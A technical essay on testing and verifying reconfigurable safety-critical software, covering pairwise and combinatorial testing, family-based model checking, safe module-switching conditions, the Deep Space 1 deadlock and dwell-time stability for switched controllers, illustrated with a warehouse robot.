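A system that cannot rearrange itself lacks one way to work around failures, and Part 7 of IEC 61508 gives this as the purpose of dynamic reconfiguration. Supporters of keeping self-chosen functions out can reply that redundancy does the same job more simply. If three computers perform the same calculation and vote, the two working ones can outvote a faulty one without any switch or selector.

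This is a good answer for a power station, which has room for extra equipment and can usually shut down the reactor if too much of it fails. It is less help to the pipeline inspection robot that loses one of its six thrusters, because the robot then has to steer differently with the remaining five, and voting among computers does not give it a way to do that.

Refusal also leaves the decision to people, who may be too far away, may be too slow, or may lack information that the software has. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not realise that there is black ice on the road, cannot see why the automated car is going so carefully, and takes over.

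Knight's staff were present but made matters worse. According to the SEC, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too. A self-selecting router would hardly have solved this. The SEC criticised the lack of a control to block orders once the firm's total exposure passed a set limit. Such a control is a monitor with one simple rule, and it could have stopped the orders long before anyone understood the fault.

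The case for refusal may also weaken with time. Lundteigen explains that safety systems made their decisions with electromechanical relays until the 1980s. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems. They found relays easier to understand and verify, and they feared that software could hide faults for years or acquire new ones with every update. Their refusal was reasonable, because the methods for developing and checking such software were still immature. But programmable controllers had advantages, such as reporting their own faults and handling plants too large for relay wiring. Industry spent the 1990s working out how to use them safely, and IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998.

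## Can all the combinations of modules be checked?

The warehouse robot's five modules give 32 combinations, and its engineers could test the 20 permitted ones in a few days. Thirty modules would give 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 combinations. At one minute per test, testing each one once would take more than 2,000 years.

There seem to be too many combinations to check them all, but a failure that depends on only two modules can be found without doing so, because the state of the other 28 makes no difference to it. Thirty modules form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. Each pair has four on/off settings, so there are only 1,740 pairwise settings to check, and each test checks 435 of them, one for each pair. Whether checking is feasible therefore depends on how many modules it takes to cause a failure.

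### How two working modules cause a failure

The classic example comes from telephone exchanges. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation. Call forwarding can send calls to another number when the line is busy. If a customer has both, a second call should trigger both the tone and the forwarding. Each function does what its designers intended, but nobody decided which should go first. Engineers call this a *feature interaction*, or an interaction fault when it makes the system fail.

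The warehouse robot could have a similar problem. Suppose its energy-saving module makes the sensors take readings less often, which is harmless while the robot drives itself slowly. The remote-assistance module lets a person steer using those readings. With both modules on, the person may be looking at readings that are a second old, and a robot moving at 2 metres per second will have travelled 2 metres since then.

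The *order* of an interaction fault is the number of modules that must be specifically on or off for it to appear. *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from Libpng, a library for PNG images. The code for one option uses a variable that exists only if a second option is on. The library therefore fails to compile when the first is on and the second is off, which is a fault of order two.

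### Testing every configuration

Exhaustive testing is sometimes possible, because rules exclude many combinations and computers can run tests in parallel. In *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017), Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues tried it on JHipster, an open-source program that generates web applications. JHipster had 48 options, such as the type of database, and 15 rules about combining them, which allowed 162,508 configurations. The team excluded some that were hard to automate or of little interest to users, made a few other adjustments, and tested all the remaining 26,256.

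Two people spent four months building the test system. Eighty machines then ran it over four nights and used 4,376 hours of processor time, or ten minutes per configuration. Although this was a stable release, 9,376 configurations (35.7 per cent) failed. Six interaction faults explained 99.1 per cent of the failures. Five of these faults involved two options and one involved four. More than a third of all failures came from one fault, a missing dependency that caused failures only when a user combined the MariaDB database with the Gradle build tool.

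Even when every configuration is tested, faults can remain in code that the tests don't run. JHipster's tests executed about 45 per cent of the Java code on average. Exhaustive testing also suits web applications better than robots, because computers can build and test software overnight, while a braking test needs a floor, a heavy pallet and somebody to reload it.

### Testing every pair

*Pairwise testing* uses a set of configurations in which every permitted setting of every pair of modules occurs at least once. The warehouse robot's five modules form ten pairs with 40 settings. The rules exclude two of these: fast driving with the camera off, and fast driving with energy saving on. Five tests cover the other 38:

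| Test | Fast driving | Depth camera | Energy saving | Load lifting | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | off | on | on |
| 2 | on | on | off | off | off |
| 3 | off | off | off | on | off |
| 4 | off | off | on | off | on |
| 5 | off | on | on | on | off |

Test 4 can reveal the delay in remote assistance. Test 1 has both fast driving and load lifting on, but it can reveal that the robot brakes too slowly in that configuration only if somebody makes it brake from full speed with a heavy pallet on a raised fork.

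Pairwise testing can miss faults of order three. Suppose remote assistance slightly limits the robot's speed. The robot then stops in time during test 1, and the braking fault appears only when fast driving and load lifting are on and remote assistance is off. None of the five tests includes that combination.

If no rules restrict how 30 modules can be combined, eight tests are enough to cover all four on/off combinations of every pair. Engineers switch every module on in the first test and in three of the other seven, choosing a different set of three for each module. There are 35 such sets, enough for 30 modules. Any two modules are both on in the first test. Each is on in four tests, but not the same four, so each is also on at least once while the other is off. Because they share the first test, together they take up at most 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 tests, so both are off in at least one.

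Higher orders need more tests, but the number grows much more slowly than the number of settings:

| Order covered | Groups of modules | On/off settings | Tests that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | 1,740 | 8 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 32,480 | 78 |
| 4 | 27,405 | 438,480 | 202 |
| 6 | 593,775 | 38,001,600 | 1,109 |

The last three figures come from imagining that engineers toss a coin for every module in every test. A particular setting of six modules then has a 1 in 64 chance of occurring in each test. After N tests, the expected number of settings that have never occurred is

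38,001,600 × (63/64)ᴺ

This falls below 1 at N = 1,109, so at least one set of 1,109 tests must miss none. Smaller sets may exist. *A Remark on Downlink Massive Random Access* (2026), a paper on wireless communication that uses the same mathematics, notes that finding the exact minimum is an open problem in general. Mathematicians have solved it for pairs of two-valued options.

### How well the samples do

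Because Halin and colleagues knew the result for every JHipster configuration, they could calculate what smaller selections would have found:

| Selection | Tests | Faults found, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| The JHipster developers' own choice | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 12 | 2.7 on average |
| Random | 41 | 4.5 on average |
| Every pair | 41 | 5 |
| Random | 126 | 5.3 on average |
| Every group of three | 126 | 6 |

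The developers had picked popular configurations and kept the number low because their free testing service could run only five builds at once. This protected most users from new faults in common configurations but left rarer combinations untested. The set for groups of three also included the fault of order four, but only by chance.

Random selection did almost as well as pairwise testing here because most of the faults affected many configurations, but it can easily miss a fault that depends on a rare combination. One fault appeared only in the 128 configurations, out of 26,256, that combined the MongoDB database with login through a social network. A random selection of 41 configurations has about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of those 128, whereas a complete pairwise set always does.

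Medeiros and colleagues compared ten selection methods using 135 known faults in 24 systems written in C, including the Linux kernel and the Apache web server. For each fault, they checked whether a method had selected a configuration that contained it, so the quality of the tests did not affect the result. Pairwise selection and all the higher orders caught more than 92 per cent of the faults, and orders five and six caught them all. Switching everything on and then everything off, which requires much less testing, caught around 80 per cent.

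### What rules do to the number of tests

That comparison ignored the rules between options and treated each source file separately. Medeiros and colleagues then added the Linux kernel's 293,826 rule clauses. Selecting tests for groups of three options ran out of memory on a computer with 120 gigabytes. Their pairwise tool still worked, but its shortcuts left out some permitted pairs, so it missed faults that a complete pairwise set would have caught. An organisation that relies on pairwise testing should therefore check separately that its tool has covered every permitted pair.

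Pairwise tools have improved a great deal since then. Krupke, Perk and colleagues (2025), in *How Low Can We Go?*, computed small pairwise sets for 47 systems and proved for more than half of them that no smaller set exists. Their main argument also works for the warehouse robot. Consider these five settings:

- fast driving on, load lifting on
- fast driving on, load lifting off
- camera off, energy saving off
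- camera off, energy saving on
- camera on, energy saving on

No permitted configuration can contain two of them, so each needs its own test, and four tests can never be enough.

The results show that the number of options is a poor guide to the amount of testing:

| System | Options | Rule clauses | Smallest pairwise set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TightVNC, remote desktop software | 28 | 39 | 8 |
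| BusyBox, a set of Unix tools | 1,050 | 996 | 20 |
| FreeBSD, an operating system | 1,397 | 15,692 | 41 |
| A financial services system | 771 | 7,238 | 4,340 |

The number of rules isn't a good guide to the number of tests either, since FreeBSD has twice as many rules as the financial system and needs about a hundredth of the tests. Settings that exclude one another drive the number of tests up. If a system has two lists of 60 alternatives and every configuration uses one from each, there are 3,600 pairs, and each test can cover only one of them. Designers who want a system that needs few tests should therefore be wary of long lists of alternatives.

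In *Efficient Heuristics and Exact Methods for Pairwise Interaction Sampling*, Fekete, Keldenich and colleagues (2025) describe a program that, within an hour, found a pairwise set and proved it the smallest possible for 85 per cent of 55 systems. These included the largest published examples, with about 500 million permitted pairwise settings, for which earlier tools had found no complete set. A system's size is therefore no longer a good reason to skip pairwise testing. They describe doing the same for groups of three or more as a major open question.

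### How many factors real failures involve

Whether testing pairs, or even groups of six, is enough depends on the faults in real software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares 329 error reports from a NASA scientific data system with earlier collections. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97 per cent of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than six.

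The faults that Medeiros and colleagues collected follow a similar pattern:

| Options involved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 75 | 38 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pattern the "interaction rule". According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies found that covering groups of four to six factors detected every fault that exhaustive testing did. NIST adds that this still does not guarantee finding all defects.

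These collections probably underrepresent complex faults. A failure that needs nine conditions happens rarely and is hard to reproduce, so it is less likely to end up in a database with a full explanation. Only 109 of the 342 software-related medical recalls had enough detail to count the conditions. The JHipster study is better evidence because it tested every configuration instead of relying on reports. It found no fault that needed more than four conditions, but it covers only one program.

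The evidence is also less reassuring for software that makes its own plans. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of the Remote Agent, which planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. It is the system in their comparison most like a selector. Pairwise testing detected over 80 per cent of two classes of planning fault, but only about half of the faults in the program's engine and interfaces. The study did not examine how many conditions had to combine to trigger the missed faults.

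Slowdowns can be harder to find than crashes. *Detecting Performance-Relevant Changes in Configurable Software Systems* (2025) considers a slowdown that requires many features to be on together and appears in a single configuration. A robot whose monitor must react within 0.2 seconds could have such a fault if several modules, each harmless alone, together used too much processor time.

An organisation that cannot run a complete set of tests can still measure what share of the combinations its tests cover. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compared 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source projects. They found that this share is a valid predictor of how well a set detects faults. A team with time for only half its planned tests should therefore choose the half that covers the most combinations.

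### Checking the whole family in one model

Sampling always leaves some configurations untested. *Family-based verification* avoids this by reasoning about all configurations together. In *Model Checking Lots of Systems* (2010), Classen and colleagues proposed doing this with a *featured transition system*, a diagram of a program's states in which each transition has a condition on which modules are on. A configuration has only the transitions whose conditions it meets.

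Suppose the robot's engineers want to know whether it can ever drive fast with its fork raised. A small model has four states and three transitions:

| From | To | Condition | Permitted configurations that can get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| parked, fork down | parked, fork up | load lifting on | 10 |
| parked, fork up | driving slowly, fork up | none | 10 |
| driving slowly, fork up | driving fast, fork up | fast driving on | 2 |

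The model checker starts with all 20 permitted configurations and collects the conditions along the path. Load lifting is on in ten of them. By the last state, the collected condition is

load lifting and fast driving

Under the robot's rules, only remote assistance can then vary, which leaves two configurations. A single search has covered all 20 configurations and identified the two modules responsible. The designers could forbid the pair, leaving 18 permitted configurations, or keep all 20 by making motor control block acceleration while the fork is raised.

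With 30 modules and no rules, the same condition would cover 2²⁸ = 268,435,456 configurations. The search would take no longer, because the other 28 modules don't appear in any of the conditions. The advantage shrinks as more modules affect the same states, and in the worst case the checker must check every configuration separately.

*Long-Term Average Cost in Featured Transition Systems* (2016) reports that Classen and colleagues' method was 2 to 38 times as fast as checking each variant individually, and that a later version was faster by several orders of magnitude. Halin and colleagues describe a comparison on six real systems in which family-based checking found the same faults as checking every variant, in much less time.

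Iosif-Lazăr (2016), in *Lightweight Methods for Effective Verification of Software Product Lines with Off-the-Shelf Tools*, notes that most analysis tools can examine only one variant at a time, and that building special tools to examine many together is expensive. He rewrites the variants as options that the program chooses while running, so that ordinary tools can analyse them together. Self-changing software already has this form, which should make it easier to check than a conventional product line.

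A model that leaves out the battery cannot show that lifting a pallet while accelerating draws too much current, and checks at run time have the same limit. Tests on the real robot could show this even if nobody had thought of the battery beforehand, so modelling and testing work best together.

### What would settle the question for a given system

One answer is to prove that the modules are independent, meaning that nothing one module does can affect another. Engineers could then test each module separately. More often, they can prove only that groups of modules are independent of each other. Thirty modules in six independent groups of five would need 6 × 32 = 192 tests instead of about a billion.

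The aircraft with four groups of computers, described by Bieber, Boniol and colleagues, could benefit in the same way. If partitioning isolates the groups from one another, engineers need to check only 4 × 6 = 24 arrangements instead of 1,296. This reduction would no longer be possible if applications could move to any free spare.

A proof that modules are independent has to cover more than software. Two of the robot's modules can have separate memory and processor time but still share a battery, a set of wheels and a slippery floor.

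Where modules do affect one another, testers can instead use a measured limit on how many conditions combine to cause a failure. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that if a long history of failures in one type of application includes none with more than four conditions, testers might aim to cover all combinations of five. A manufacturer without such a history could exhaustively test a smaller version of its system to see how many conditions its faults involve. Such a limit is weaker than a proof because a new module could introduce a failure that exceeds it.

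Supporters of an approved list consider sampling a good way to find faults early, but not a replacement for approval. The five pairwise tests leave 15 of the robot's 20 configurations untried, which aviation practice would not accept. The list can still be longer than one might expect given that each added on/off module can double the number of configurations, particularly if tests run automatically. Ten such modules give at most 1,024 configurations, and Halin and colleagues tested about 25 times as many.

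Checking choices at run time avoids listing every combination, but the model used for the check may rely on assumptions about how modules interact. The formula for the underwater vehicle adds up the measurement rates of its sensors, which is correct only if the sensors do not disturb one another. With three sensors, engineers could test that assumption in all seven combinations before the mission.

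With a monitor, engineers only have to test combinations of the modules that affect the behaviour it monitors. If the warehouse robot's braking depends only on fast driving, load lifting and energy saving, there are six permitted combinations to test instead of 20. The engineers still have to show that the camera and remote assistance do not affect braking.

Opponents of letting software in critical systems choose its own functions can object that sampling means inferring from tested configurations how untested ones will behave, a kind of inference that nuclear regulators reject. This objection is strongest for systems with many modules that share hardware, and much weaker for a system with so few modules that engineers can test every combination.

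Each of these tests keeps the system in one configuration. Kuhn and colleagues caution that combinatorial testing may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events. A robot that changes its configuration during a shift is such a system, and its 20 permitted configurations allow 380 different switches from one to another.

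## Is switching safe when every configuration is safe?

The warehouse robot can fail while changing from one configuration to another, even if its engineers have tested all 20 permitted configurations and found no faults. Each of the 380 possible direct switches can happen with the fork up or down, with the robot moving or standing still, and with or without a remote operator's instruction on its way. If 50 such situations matter, the engineers have 19,000 cases to consider. A failure of this kind occurred in the avionics simulation by Lukić, Durak and colleagues, where a series of switches delayed an application that was not switching.

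A robot needs to switch at the right moment and to wait long enough between switches. Software engineers focus on choosing the moment because they worry mostly about what a module leaves behind when it stops. Control engineers usually focus on the wait because a machine can become unstable by alternating between controllers that each work well alone.

### What a module leaves behind

A module that stops may leave work unfinished. If the manager removes load lifting while a pallet is halfway up to a shelf, no other module can finish the job.

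A module that is switched off may also leave data that its successor misreads. For example, a second camera module, added for dim light, might store distances in millimetres while the original module uses metres. If the original module takes over the stored numbers unchanged, it will place a rack that is 500 millimetres away at 500 metres.

Messages in transit during a switch cause a third problem. A remote operator may send the instruction "full speed" when it means 2 metres per second. If fast driving switches on before the message arrives, the robot accelerates to 3 metres per second.

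Replacing a module can cause a failure even when the module is idle, as Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues show in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*. In their example, a web portal gets a security token from an authentication component and passes it to a processing component, which asks the authentication component to verify the token before starting work. The authentication component is idle between issuing the token and verifying it. If an administrator replaces it during that time with one that uses stronger encryption, the new component cannot validate the old token, and the session fails, although it would have succeeded with either version throughout.

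### Quiescence

Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee gave the classic condition for a safe replacement in *The Evolving Philosophers Problem* (1990). They treat a running system as a set of components that carry out *transactions*, pieces of work that may involve several components and always end within a limited time. A component is *quiescent* when

- it is not in the middle of a transaction that it started,
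- it will not start a new one,
- it is not working on a transaction for another component, and
- no other component has started, or will start, a transaction that still needs it.

The procedure for reaching this state has five steps:

1. From a map of which components can call which, the manager finds every component that could ask the target for work, directly or through others.
2. It tells the target and all these components to start no new transactions of their own. They continue to answer requests, because otherwise a component waiting for an answer could never finish.
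3. It waits until all the unfinished transactions have ended. The target is now quiescent.
4. It disconnects the target, puts the replacement in its place, hands over any data and connects the replacement.
5. It lets the other components start new transactions again.

To remove the load-lifting module, the robot's manager would first instruct the transport planner and remote assistance not to start anything new. The manager would remove the module only after the fork had put its pallet on the shelf and come down.

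This is safe but disruptive. In the web example, the portal cannot accept new sessions until the replacement is complete, even those that would have reached the authentication component much later.

The procedure also depends on transactions ending. A jammed fork may be the reason for switching load lifting off, but its transaction never ends, so the module never becomes quiescent. Quiescence therefore suits planned changes better than recovery from faults. To recover from a fault, the core needs a way to abandon unfinished work and bring the hardware into a known state.

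### Weaker conditions

Vandewoude and colleagues proposed a less disruptive condition, called *tranquillity*, in 2007. It lets the manager replace a component in the middle of a transaction if the transaction has not used it yet or will not use it again. Tranquillity covers only the component that started the transaction and the components it calls directly. It assumes that components further down the chain are independent and can work with either version.

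This assumption fails in the web example. After issuing the token, the authentication component has finished its work for the portal and has not yet begun any for the processing component. It therefore counts as tranquil at a point when switching it is unsafe. Baresi and colleagues add that engineers may find it hard to tell whether the assumption holds for their system.

Their own condition, *version consistency*, requires each transaction, including everything it sets off indirectly, to use only the old version or only the new one. To check this, each component keeps two kinds of mark for each transaction. A "future" mark means the transaction may still call the component through a particular neighbour, and a "past" mark means it already has. The manager may replace an idle component if no transaction has left both kinds of mark on it.

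| Condition | Session started, no token yet | Token issued, not yet verified | Token verified, session continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | allows replacement | allows it, and the session fails | allows replacement |
| Quiescence | waits | waits | waits |
| Tranquillity | allows replacement | allows it, and the session fails | allows replacement |
| Version consistency | allows replacement | waits | allows replacement |

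A suitable moment may never come if some transaction is always using the component. The manager can then run both versions side by side, sending old transactions to the old version and new ones to the new version until the old one has no work left. If there is not enough memory for both, it can hold back new transactions. Baresi and colleagues warn that if a held-back transaction has reserved something that another one needs, the two can deadlock, each waiting indefinitely for the other.

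For version consistency, the manager needs information about what each transaction may still call, and the components must exchange extra messages to keep the marks up to date. The method also relies on the connections between components staying the same, so it is better suited to replacing one camera module with another than to switching a module off.

All three conditions treat the replacement as instantaneous, which is reasonable for a web service but often wrong for a machine. *MORPH* (Braberman, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2015) describes a drone that collects samples with a gripper on an arm. If the gripper breaks, the drone can switch to examining them with an infra-red camera, but the arm would block the view, and folding it in the air is risky. The drone therefore has to find a place to land and fold its arm before the software reconfigures. None of this appears in a map of which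 component calls which. The warehouse robot's designers likewise have to define a safe point partly by the height of the fork and the speed of the wheels.

### Handing over the data

Once the manager reaches a safe point, it may have to carry data from the outgoing module to the incoming one. Porter and Rodrigues Filho, in *A Programming Language for Sound Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe a protocol for this in their language, Dana. The system queues new calls to the outgoing module and lets the calls in progress finish. The outgoing module then translates its data into a common format that both modules support, the incoming module translates it into its own format, and the queued calls proceed. For the two camera modules, the common format would state the unit of distance.

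Correct translation protects the modules being swapped, but a switch can still cause problems elsewhere in the system. Suppose the transport planner has stored a figure of 40 seconds for a trip to the loading bay, based on fast driving. The manager switches fast driving off, but the figure stays in the planner. A robot that had always driven slowly could never have produced that figure, so no test of the slow configuration included it. Porter and Rodrigues Filho call the result a *hybrid state machine*, a mixture of two tested programs that is not the same as either. The mixture also depends on when the switch happened, so there is no limit to how many can arise.

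They propose as a minimum requirement that, after a switch, the system must be in a state that the new configuration could have reached by itself. Testers could at least have covered such a state. Dana enforces this partly by letting a module place lasting references to objects only inside objects that it created, which disappear when the module does. Porter and Rodrigues Filho support the design with a sketch of a proof but leave one gap, because a module can still return data that makes sense only for that module, such as the 40-second estimate. The robot's designers would have to delete such figures or label them with the configuration that produced them.

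### No general test for a correct switch

Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996) proved in *A formal framework for on-line software version change* that it is in general *undecidable* whether a change to a running program is valid. This means that no algorithm can take any program and any proposed change and always decide correctly whether the change is safe at a given moment.

Baresi and colleagues give a short proof for their own definition of a correct change. A program calculates g(g(2)), and its specification requires the answer 0. The old version of g always returns 0. The new version, g′, returns 1 for the input 2 and returns 0 for the input 1. For any other input, it first runs some arbitrary program h and then returns 0. Both versions are correct on their own:

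old version: g(g(2)) = g(0) = 0

new version: g′(g′(2)) = g′(1) = 0

If the switch happens between the two calls, the program calculates

g′(g(2)) = g′(0)

which runs h and gives an answer only if h eventually stops. A tool that could judge every switch could therefore tell whether any program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

The proof relies on h being any program, with unlimited memory. The warehouse robot has a fixed set of modules, and its designers can limit how much data each one keeps. A program with limited memory has a limited number of states, so if it runs for more steps than it has states, it must have returned to an earlier one. Without new input, it will then repeat the same cycle forever. A tool can therefore settle the question by following the program until it stops or returns to an earlier state. If inputs can vary, the tool has to follow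 every possible branch, but their number is still finite.

A check that is possible in principle can still take too long to run. With 64 bits of data, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, and a tool that examined a million per second would need more than 500,000 years. Engineers therefore either check a simplified model or rely on conditions such as quiescence, which guarantee a correct switch but also rule out some harmless ones. The undecidability result is a good argument against software that writes or downloads new modules and relies on a tool to approve every change, but a weak argument against software with a fixed set of small modules.

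Researchers also disagree about what makes a change correct. According to *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012), Gupta and colleagues accept a change if the program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached from its own start. Hayden and colleagues object that this definition rejects some changes users would want. For example, a file server's new version may limit the number of connections from one computer. If a computer is already over the limit and keeps its connections open, the server may never reach a state that the new version could have reached. The definition also accepts a change that cuts off every user, which is what updating the server without a restart is meant to avoid.

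They conclude that programmers should state what each change must preserve, such as a database client's ability to retrieve whatever it stored before the change. Their software merges the old program, the new program and the code that converts the data into one program that can switch at any permitted point. Ordinary verification tools can then check the statement for all those points together. In tests on several small programs and six releases of the database Redis, the tools found errors in the conversion code, some planted by the team and some accidental. Checking took about four times as long as for a single version. The method handles only programs that do one thing at a time, which excludes most robots. The robot's designers could still write similar statements, such as that the recorded height of the fork matches its real height after every switch.

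### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

When several tasks run at once, a delay of a fraction of a second can make a switch fail. NASA's Remote Agent, the planning software on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, had such a failure in flight, which Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. Early the next morning, when it had achieved 70 per cent of its objectives, the ground team noticed that it had not carried out a command. The part that executes plans had stopped because two of its tasks were waiting for each other.

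One of the tasks slept until an event woke it. Before sleeping, it compared two counts to check whether any events had arrived while it was busy. In flight, an event arrived after the comparison but before the task fell asleep, so the task missed it and stayed asleep. The other task would not send the next event until it received a signal from the sleeping task.

Havelund and colleagues had found an error with the same pattern two years earlier, in another part of the same software. In the spring of 1997, they modeled some of the software's central functions and checked the model with Spin, a model checker that tries every order in which the tasks can take their steps. They found five errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would probably have missed them. The error whose pattern later recurred was in the program that checks whether conditions the tasks depend on, such as a camera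 being on, still hold. If a condition failed just after the check, the program went to sleep without detecting the failure. Havelund and colleagues recommended making the check and the decision to sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

This did not prevent the failure in flight, because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 study had ended. The study was a trial of the method, and its team was neither assigned to check the whole program nor given the resources to do so. More than 300 hours of testing on the flight system test bed also missed the error, because the exact timing that triggers it never occurred there.

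The spacecraft was never in serious danger, since a single command could disable the Remote Agent. The ground team found the cause the same day, and the software completed the remaining objectives that Friday. The team wrote a fix but did not send it, because they had not tested it enough and thought the error was very unlikely to recur. Meanwhile, Havelund and colleagues took up a challenge to find the error without being told where it was. They received the code on Friday and had reproduced the deadlock by Sunday, partly because some of them recognised the pattern.

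Although the deadlock did not come from replacing a module, any module manager also checks a condition and then acts on it. The warehouse robot's manager checks that load lifting is idle and then removes it. If a lifting request arrives between these steps, it goes to a module that no longer exists. Dana's protocol avoids this by blocking new calls before it waits for the old ones to finish.

The 1997 study took 12 person-weeks of modelling and about a week of checking, so the method is practical for the small part of a program that carries out switches. Humphrey and Muñoz (2024), in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, used Spin for this purpose on NASA's ICAROUS, software for drones that engages and disengages functions according to their priority. Their model covered only three parts of the system. Each function has a final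 cleanup step, but Spin showed that when the landing function took over from the function that follows the flight plan, the software marked the flight-plan function as finished without running this step. They changed the model so that the interrupted function always cleans up first, and Spin confirmed the correction.

### Two stable controllers that fail together

Even a perfect handover of work and data can be unsafe if it happens at the wrong point in a movement. In *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, Hespanha and Morse call it well known that a system's state can grow without limit when the system switches between controllers that are each stable.

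Suppose x is the robot's sideways distance from the middle of an aisle and y is its heading error, both in suitable units. Each driving module steers the robot back to the middle, where x and y are zero. In the equations below, x′ and y′ are the rates at which x and y change:

slow driving (system 1): x′ = −0.1x + y, y′ = −10x − 0.1y

fast driving (system 2): x′ = −0.1x + 10y, y′ = −x − 0.1y

In fast driving, the same heading error carries the robot sideways ten times as quickly, so the module steers more gently. This example exaggerates the difference to make the effect clear. With either module alone, the robot weaves from side to side in ever smaller swings. On a graph of x and y, its path is an elliptical spiral towards zero. Each turn takes 2π/√10 ≈ 1.99 time units and multiplies the error by e^(−0.199), a reduction of about 18 per cent.

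Suppose the selector uses fast driving when x and y have the same sign and slow driving when they have opposite signs. Having the same sign roughly means that the robot is moving away from the middle. The ellipse for slow driving is √10 times as tall as it is wide, and the ellipse for fast driving is √10 times as wide as it is tall. The robot follows each ellipse only from its short axis to its long axis, so every quarter-turn multiplies the error by √10 × e^(−0.0497) ≈ 3.01.

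| After | Module used | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 1 | 0 |
| first quarter-turn | slow driving | 0 | −3.0 |
| second quarter-turn | fast driving | −9.1 | 0 |
| third quarter-turn | slow driving | 0 | 27.2 |
| fourth quarter-turn | fast driving | 82.0 | 0 |

A full turn multiplies the error by 100 × e^(−0.199) ≈ 82. A robot that starts 1 centimetre from the middle of the aisle would be 82 centimetres away after two time units, unless it hit a shelf first. With the opposite rule, the same two modules would reduce the error to less than 1 per cent of its original size in one turn.

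A selector could follow the harmful rule without its designer intending it, if it responded to something that changes in step with the robot's weaving, such as how much of the aisle the camera can see. Testing each switch separately would not reveal the problem, because the robot settles after any single switch and the danger comes from repeated switching.

Engineers have known of such examples for decades. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* constructs one by switching according to the region of the graph, following an example in *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems* (Branicky, 1998).

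### How long to wait

*Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains the usual remedy in terms of energy. Each switch can inject energy into the system, and a stable controller needs time to dissipate it. To calculate how much time, engineers choose for each module a measure of the error that shrinks steadily while the module is active, called a *Lyapunov function*. For the two driving modules, suitable measures are

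V₁ = 10x² + y² and V₂ = x² + 10y²

While slow driving is active, V₁ changes at the rate

V₁′ = 20x(−0.1x + y) + 2y(−10x − 0.1y) = −2x² − 0.2y² = −0.2V₁

The xy terms cancel, so V₁ falls to e^(−0.2τ) of its earlier value after a time τ. The same calculation for fast driving gives V₂′ = −0.2V₂.

At a switch, x and y stay the same but the measure changes. V₂ is never more than ten times V₁, and V₁ is never more than ten times V₂. From the moment after one switch to the moment after the next, the active measure therefore changes by a factor of at most

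10 × e^(−0.2τ)

This is less than 1 if τ > ln(10)/0.2 ≈ 11.5. If the robot always waits longer than 11.5 time units between switches, each switch starts from a smaller error than the one before, and the robot settles whatever the selector does.

The limit leaves little margin in this case. If the robot switched every 11.42 units, always at the worst point in its weaving, its error would still grow by about 0.9 per cent with each switch. For other machines, the calculated wait may be much longer than necessary.

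Hespanha and Morse set out the conditions in general form. If every module's measure shrinks at a rate of at least 2λ, and a switch multiplies the measure by at most μ, the required wait, or *dwell time*, is

τ > ln(μ)/(2λ)

According to the formula, designers can shorten the required time between switches in two ways. The first is to increase λ through stronger damping. If both driving modules reduced errors ten times as quickly, 1.15 time units would be enough. The second is to find one measure that shrinks under every module. Then μ = 1, the logarithm is zero, and the robot can switch as often as needed. No such measure exists for the two modules above, because switching between them can make the error grow, but engineers can aim for one when they develop a set of controllers together.

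### Waiting without being trapped

A fixed wait is simple to enforce, but it keeps a bad choice in place. If the robot reaches an oily patch just after fast driving comes on, it should not have to finish the wait before slowing down. Hespanha and Morse point out that in some systems, the error can grow without limit before a fixed wait is over.

They prove that it is enough for switches to be slow on average. The number of switches in any period of length T may be as high as

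N₀ + T/τ

where N₀ allows for an occasional burst. The robot could then switch to its fallback at once and make up for it by staying there longer. Engineers have to calculate the average separately, because Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, show with a counterexample that a wait that is safe as a fixed minimum may be unsafe as an average. The figure of 11.5 for the driving modules is safe for both, since its derivation only counts switches and adds up the time between them.

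Stability in this sense means only that the error eventually dies away. With N₀ = 3 and an average wait of 12 time units, the robot is allowed to make the three switches in the table above before its long pause. It would eventually settle, but only after going 82 centimetres off course. For a robot between shelves, engineers also need to limit the largest error, so they have to keep N₀ small or forbid switching while the error is large.

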